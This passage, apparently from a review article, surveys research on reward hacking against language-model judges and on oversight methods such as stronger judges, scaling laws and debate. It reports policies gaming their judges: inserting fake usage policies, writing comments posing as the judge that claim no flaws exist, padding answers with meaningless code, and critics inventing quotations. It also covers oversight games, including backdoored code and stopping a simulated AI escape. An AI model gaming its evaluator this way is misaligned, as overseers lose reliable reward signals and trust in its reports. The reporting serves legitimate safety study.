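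A test on HealthBench suggests that training with the weak judge eventually did some harm. The medical policy trained with that judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It still scored higher than before training, but it had lost a quarter of its gain, which stopping at step 200 would have avoided. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain.

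Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point or one that only touched on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Training also did not lead to exotic tricks like the fake usage policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

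The panel may have rejected some credits that were deserved. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap of only 4 to 6 points on fixed answers accompanied a large difference in training, although each configuration ran only once.

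### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge cannot correct for a quality that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became 2.8 times as long. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every false statement it might make.

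The strong judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated without a rubric. The rating fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65. Some of the decline under the weak judge therefore came from that judge's errors, and the rest probably came from the rubrics.

These results also weaken the evidence from HealthBench, which uses rubrics too. Those rubrics give 76% of their weight to things an answer should include, so a policy could score higher by writing longer answers that a reader would like less.

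### Reward-model size and the point of decline

The idea that a stronger judge delays reward hacking goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and had it label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used each to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The reference score rose at first and later fell, following this formula:

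R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in the reference score. d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and is the square root of the KL divergence between the output distributions of the current and starting policies. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement and was nearly the same for every reward model. The constant β sets how quickly improvement turns into decline, and fell steadily as the reward models got larger.

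The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and equals β × d there. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.4, at a distance of 2.7. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak gain to 1.8 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore allow much more useful training. But as long as β is positive, the reference score will fall if the policy moves far enough.

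Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that the formula might not hold for models that can. The fake usage policies described above suggest that some newer models can at least produce answers that manipulate a judge, whether or not they do so deliberately.

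The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits these methods. In predicting how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, the formula had about half the error of a simpler quadratic curve.

### Larger policies do not always widen the gap

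Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy finds a judge's errors faster. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters with the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher reference score and gained less from training. Both policies reached their highest reference score at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was almost the same. The result was similar with a much larger reward model.

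Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three sizes, including the original, the share of new credits that were incorrect started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The policies ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the panel scored the larger ones higher, so the gap between judge and panel was smaller for them.

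In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger policies peaked sooner with a reasoning judge, but not with an answer-only judge. Together, the three experiments give no general rule. Larger policies may be better at exploiting a judge, but they can also find more good answers, so they can raise their scores for longer by actually improving. None of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the most capable models.

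### When the policy is more accurate than the judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what a judge can contribute once the model it evaluates is at least as accurate as the judge. They consider a developer who wants to know how often a model is right. The developer has a few answers graded by experts and unlimited verdicts from a judge, and uses the expert grades to correct the judge's bias. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' grades. With the best possible correction, each expert grade is worth

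1 / (1 − ρ²)

grades without a judge. At ρ = 0.9 that is about 5.3, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 1.3. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² cannot exceed one half for right-or-wrong verdicts. The judge can then at most double the value of the expert grades, so 500 grades plus any number of verdicts are worth no more than 1,000 grades alone. In their experiments, the real savings were usually smaller.

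As the policy improves, a fixed judge can reach a limit where it can no longer replace more than half of the expert grades. Suppose the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. While the policy solves 60% of the problems, the limit does not apply. Once the policy solves 95%, the limit applies because a program that accepts every answer would be right 95% of the time, more often than the judge.

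The theorem is about measuring models, but another result from the same work suggests what could go wrong in training them. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by answering each one itself, and it gets 80 right. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 of the others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 of the others. Model B is better, with 95 correct answers to A's 85. But the judge marks a model down only on questions that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for copying the judge's answers, and its accuracy would move towards 80%.

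A judge that usually agrees with experts can still make large errors of this kind. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 92% agreement could overrate one model by 8 points and underrate another by 8, so in the worst case an apparent gain of up to 16 points between two checkpoints could be false. The reversal in the example happens because the judge has to answer each question itself. A judge that can check an answer without being able to produce it may stay more accurate than the policy for much longer.

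### Overseeing stronger models in games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones in four games. It measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A model rated 400 points higher than another should win about 91% of comparisons between them.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
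|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of players find the one secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers calculated these success rates from fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, rather than observing them directly. The rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Each figure is for the number of steps that worked best.

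Whether the overseer falls behind as both sides improve depends on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but were hardly any better at beating one. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues told these models to deceive the overseer, and none of the models learned from playing. A policy in reinforcement learning usually isn't told to deceive, but it can make thousands of attempts against the same judge, and training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. The success rates therefore don't predict how a training run would go, but they show that a large difference in ability can be a problem even before any training against the judge.

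### Cheap judges can be accurate

A "cheaper" judge may have a lower price per call, fewer parameters or shorter reasoning, but none of these determines its accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several other candidates against their panel before choosing the two judges for training.

| Candidate judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement, science | False acceptances, medicine | False acceptances, science |
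|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-5 did. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more total parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but wrongly accepted criteria five to seven times as often. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel about as often as GPT-OSS-20B but made more false acceptances, so GPT-OSS-20B may be the safer choice for training. However, these figures come from answers by the untrained policy, and nobody in this experiment trained a policy with GPT-OSS-20B to see whether it would stay accurate as the policy improved.

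The strong judge in the training runs, GPT-OSS-120B, used less compute per token than the policy it scored, because it activates only about 5 billion parameters for each token and the policy uses 7 billion. Its scores still stayed close to the panel's throughout training. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, it was considerably more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge. The two judges also differ in how much they reason before giving a verdict, so the experiment cannot show which difference made the stronger one more reliable.

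Better information can improve a judge without changing the model. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (*Gaia2*, 2026) describe a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps to do tasks such as updating contacts or booking a cab. They tested Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on 450 attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. When it judged each whole attempt from a list of actions and criteria, 72% of its verdicts were right, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were real successes.

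The researchers then split the judging between a program and the same Llama model. The program compared the agent's actions with a reference solution, checking details such as message IDs, order and timing. Llama judged only whether flexible text, such as the body of an email, matched the reference. Verdicts were now right 98% of the time, and 99% of accepted attempts were real successes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Llama's role, the figure for correct verdicts was 96%, although the researchers had written the prompts for Llama. Most of the improvement thus came from the reference solutions, which people had to write in advance, and from the programmed checks.

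This judge also had a weakness that appeared only in training. On search tasks, which only required sending the user an answer, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated code that contained no useful information. This code led the language model to accept the message. Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of messages, which stopped this behaviour in later runs.

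### Replacing the judge or stopping in time

A judge that would eventually fall behind can still be useful if the developer replaces it early enough. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model at regular intervals. If k reward models each guide the policy over an equal share of the distance d, the reference score ends up higher by

β × d × log k

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model brings no net gain once the policy has moved a distance of 7.4. Using four reward models in turn over the same distance would bring a gain of 5.1. The second figure assumes that each new reward model is as good on the policy's latest answers as the first was on the original ones, which requires fresh and reliable labels. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the intervals between reward models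 became too short. The prediction has some support from Singh and colleagues' finding that judges can be updated with answers from stronger models.

A developer without new labels can try to stop training before the decline. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because in the runs with GPT-4o-mini it kept rising until the end or close to it. Running the three-model panel at every checkpoint would work but would take a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can be computed with the policy alone. They gave the policy the rubric along with the question, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to write such answers without the rubric.

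Within each of the four main runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the three medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of different sizes, stopping at the signal's peak would have produced a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. But the signal measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it cannot detect harm caused by omissions in the rubric.

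## Having a second model argue before a weaker judge

A developer can keep a weak judge and add a *critic*, a model that reads each answer and argues against it before the judge decides. Researchers call this arrangement *debate*. The critic can be the policy itself with a different prompt, so it gets stronger whenever the policy does. Most of the extra compute then goes to finding errors. The judge only has to decide whether an error the critic points out is real, which is often easier than finding it.

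### What the theory assumes about each side's compute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show what debate could add. A judge with limited time can directly settle problems in the class NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

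In a small test, an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei made a related proposal the same year that builds the overseer from many model calls. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and the model then learns to give the combined answer in one step. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgement. The overseer improves with the model, but each training answer takes one model call per part.

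The 2018 result on debate assumes the debaters have unlimited compute. An honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer, which no real model could manage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that avoid this problem. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the calculation. For a long legal contract, a person might need to read only a few sentences. But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time.

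*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can do so little work. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with about a million simple steps, each combining two earlier values. The first debater writes down the result of every step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the second debater points to one. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step, one bit for its claimed result and two for its inputs. After these 23 bits, the judge knows who is right. For the hardest problems the paper covers, the number of bits still grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but the debaters again need unlimited computing power.

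| Proposal | Compute of the models | Work of the judge or overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Unlimited | Grows moderately with the length of the question |
| Amplification, 2018 | One model call for each part of the question | Splits the question and combines the answers |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Honest side needs slightly more than solving the problem takes | Fixed number of human judgements |
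| Cross-examination, 2026 | Unlimited in the general result | A few bits of the transcript |

These results describe what perfect players could achieve, and a critic trained by reinforcement learning may be far from perfect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a further difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater may be able to construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. A critic of the same strength then can't show the judge where the flaw is, so it doesn't help that the judge has little to check.

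*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt to train models to debate reading-comprehension questions. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with less trained ones. But they did almost as well when two models each argued for a different answer without seeing the other's arguments. The judges seemed to benefit mainly from the information in the speeches, and not much from the rebuttals.

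### Training a solver and a critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects a policy from reward hacking. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The task was competition mathematics at about the level of AIME, and the reference evaluator was an answer key. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The policy initially solved slightly fewer, but it quickly overtook the judge during training.

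The policy played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Each role had a private chain of thought of any length, and the judge saw only the visible response that followed. Critiques could be at most 50, 100 or 150 words long, depending on the run. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct.

Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per rollout to smooth the reward. If six of the eight favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. They compared this with training on eight verdicts from the same judge when it saw only the solution, and with training on the answer key.

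### What happened without the critic

With the judge alone, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key declined steadily.

The policy had learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters, given that letter 8 has been typed by lunch.

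The policy answered 128, but the right answer is 704. It reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, and it counted only the cases where letter 9 arrives next and gets typed first. This left out the cases where the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch, or where it arrives after some of the others are done. The policy also wrote in its solution that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

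The judge's written checks also shrank during training, from 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial, although neither its weights nor its instructions had changed. With eight verdicts per rollout, that is a drop from 24,000 words to 4,000. In the earlier FLOP formula, the length of a verdict, W, was fixed, so the developer could plan for it. Here it depended on the policy, which learned to write solutions that the judge accepted with less checking. A developer who budgets for long verdicts may therefore get short ones late in training, when the policy's answers most need checking.

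Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller when rewards came from the judge than when they came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that learns to exploit the judge on even a few prompts could do the same on many others.

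### What the critic changed

With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly the same reliability for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The judge kept working through solutions step by step. In one case, the solver gave a minimum value that the quantities in the problem could not reach. The critic explained why in a short paragraph, and the judge confirmed the explanation and rejected the answer. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

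| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

At the peak, the answer key added 4.67 points more than the judge alone, and debate added 2.11 points more than the judge alone, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. That share is uncertain because the answer key's peak comes from a single run. If that peak had been one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%.

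Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lack of a later decline more important than the 2-point difference in peaks, because a developer without an answer key cannot see the peak and would probably train past it.

Several simpler remedies failed. The solver learned to hack the reward faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it scored them one at a time. When the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, performance peaked lower and soon declined. In preliminary runs, adding a critic that was not trained alongside the solver worked no better than using the judge alone.

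### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems by itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the solver rebut the critic in a third turn slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

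This is the clearest evidence that arguments can replace some of a judge's own reasoning. Eight verdicts from the weakened judge total fewer than 400 words, compared with thousands for the standard judge. But the solver has to read the critique, reason about it in private and write a reply, and the training update has to include that turn as well. The solver is also the larger model, so total compute may not have fallen.

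The arguments were often poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it used bold text, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

### Counting the cost

Half of each training batch went to the critic, so only half of the rollouts trained the policy to solve problems. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues also used a quarter of the learning rate they used in the runs without a critic. Debate therefore needed more steps to reach its peak. The researchers don't report the total compute of either method.

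The FLOP formula gives a rough estimate of the compute used per solution. For each prompt, the training system picked one of the two turns at random and sampled several versions of it. Suppose it samples eight, and that a critique, including its private reasoning, is as long as a solution. If it picks the solver's turn, it generates eight solutions and one critique of each, and trains on the solutions. If it picks the critic's turn, it generates one solution and eight critiques of it, and trains on the critiques.

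Two prompts, one of each kind, then require 25 generated texts and 16 training updates. Generating a text takes 2NT FLOPs and learning from it takes 6NT, so the total is 146NT. Without a critic, two prompts require 16 solutions and 16 updates, or 128NT. Debate adds only 14% to the policy compute of a batch, but it trains on half as many solutions. Each solution used in training therefore takes 2.3 times as much policy compute and twice as many verdicts, before counting the extra steps from the lower learning rate.

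The critic and judge add no compute after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, that the deployed model gives only its first answer.

Kenton and colleagues do not report a run that used the extra compute for a better judge instead. More verdicts from the same judge would probably have helped little, since eight is more than the earlier formula usually recommends and the policy was exploiting systematic errors. A larger judge is a more serious alternative. In a separate test, they used the answer key to reward the critic for correctly classifying fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Some of the critic's ability to assess solutions therefore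 does not carry over to the judge's verdicts. Where enough answers have reliable labels, training a model of the policy's size to judge directly might be a better use of compute.

### A critic compared with a stronger judge

The closest result to the missing comparison comes from judges labelling fixed answers, with no training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged the answers. A critic could agree or disagree with the solver. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its own answer without a critic. The paper scores judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

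| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

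In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The share of gpt-oss-20b's correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. An argument can therefore make a judge do less checking of its own, as the policy's persuasion did in Kenton and colleagues' baseline. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before a training run without much compute.

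In the pairs where debate helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for right ones. Accepting wrong answers is usually the more damaging error in training. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge in the first pair with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the answers and critiques. They ran the test with their original instructions to the judge and again with simpler ones. The table gives macro-F1 (from 0 to 1) when the critic makes only its opening statement.

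| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Answer and critique |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The weak judge with a critic did better than the strong judge alone, and once there was a critic, the size of the judge made no difference. But the critic is as large as the strong judge, so if a critique is as long as a verdict, the critic and weak judge together use more compute than the strong judge alone. The difference is about 30% if the small and large models activate 3 and 10 billion parameters per token. Macro-F1 is higher than the strong judge's by 0.045 with the original instructions and 0.059 with the simpler ones. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one, without a critic, gave about three quarters of the improvement that adding the critic did with the original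 instructions, and about two fifths with the simpler ones. A fairer test would give the strong judge the extra 30% of compute, for example by letting it reason for longer.

Extra compute alone did not explain the benefit. Elasky and colleagues roughly doubled the compute for consultancy by having two solvers each defend an answer. With this change, the stronger of two Qwen judges did not improve significantly, and the weaker one got worse.

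The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers, critiques and rebuttals and selecting those a weak judge favoured. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 52,500 texts for about $500, and a Qwen model judged them for about $3, so almost all the money went to the debaters. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this.

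Arcadia Alignment also gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs. Critiques chosen for persuading the judge helped no more than ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose untrained critics did not help. The difference may arise because selecting among at most 20 answers changes the solver far less than a full training run does, so an ordinary critic is still good enough. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from stronger critics.

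### The critic exploits the judge as well

The critic is also rewarded for fooling the judge, and it learned to do so. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques became very long, the critic won on almost every prompt, and accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins every time, all solutions get the same low score and the solver has nothing to learn from. They believe this is the default outcome of debate training with current models. Limits of 150 words or fewer prevented it, but a subtle error may take longer to explain.

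Telling the critic to be honest made no difference after training. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution, but both critics almost never conceded and often raised trivial objections about wording. Rewards also outweighed the solver's instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training eventually brought its accuracy back to nearly the usual peak.

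Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty matters little, because the developer discards the critic. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible, whatever the truth. A solution that survives such attacks has to be very convincing. This reply has some support, because a dishonest critic mainly causes false rejections, which usually do less damage than false acceptances. But they concede that the critic's shouting and bluffing do not inspire confidence, and that limiting the length of its arguments might hide real flaws from the judge.

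Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. There too, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge with baseless criticism, so reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that this model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions at the start. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the setting less realistic. The two experiments gave different results on whether debate keeps the judge reliable, which may be due to details such as the token limit.

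Another objection is that competition mathematics has clear answers, while the tasks that most need a judge do not. A judge can check a claimed algebra mistake but may have no comparable way to check a complaint about an essay's tone. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they chose mathematics because an answer key let them measure reward hacking. For tasks without clear answers, they suggest using a stronger model as the reference evaluator. However, the fake usage policies described earlier show that the model being trained can fool such an evaluator too.

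Testing debate on mathematics may also have made it look less useful than it could be. The judge had to rule on the final answer, so even after the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. That takes much more effort than confirming the flaw, and it removes some of the advantage debate should have in theory.

An alternative to adding a critic is to use a stronger judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a policy trained long enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws, whereas a critic that trains with the policy can adapt. This is still a hypothesis, and in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a strong fixed judge stayed close to the reference panel throughout training, though that experiment used smaller policies and open-ended questions. Nobody has yet compared a policy trained with a critic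 to one trained with a stronger judge at the same total compute.

Debate also depends on the two players really competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that models with harmful aims of their own could cooperate to deceive the judge, and recommend starting with models that do not yet do so.

### A weak model as the critic

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a weak model comment on a strong model's answer instead of judging it, and the strong model then revises the answer. A comment can be useful even if it only points out that the answer missed a condition. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 followed instructions correctly in 72.1% of cases, up from 61.6%. On graduate-level science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

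Much of the gain on instructions may come from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also tried critiques chosen, where possible, for having turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts per prompt, at least one answer was correct for 77.8% of prompts without revision, 88.0% after revision with these critiques, and 90.8% after revision with ordinary critiques. They did not test revision without a critique, which would show how much the weak model contributes.

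Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to answer as it would have after reading a helpful critique. Its average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

This method uses a small model for the critiques, but it still needs an answer key or a program that can check results, because it keeps a critique only if the critique is relevant and the revised answer is correct. On tasks without either, something else would have to judge the revised answers, and the policy could learn to exploit that judge as well.
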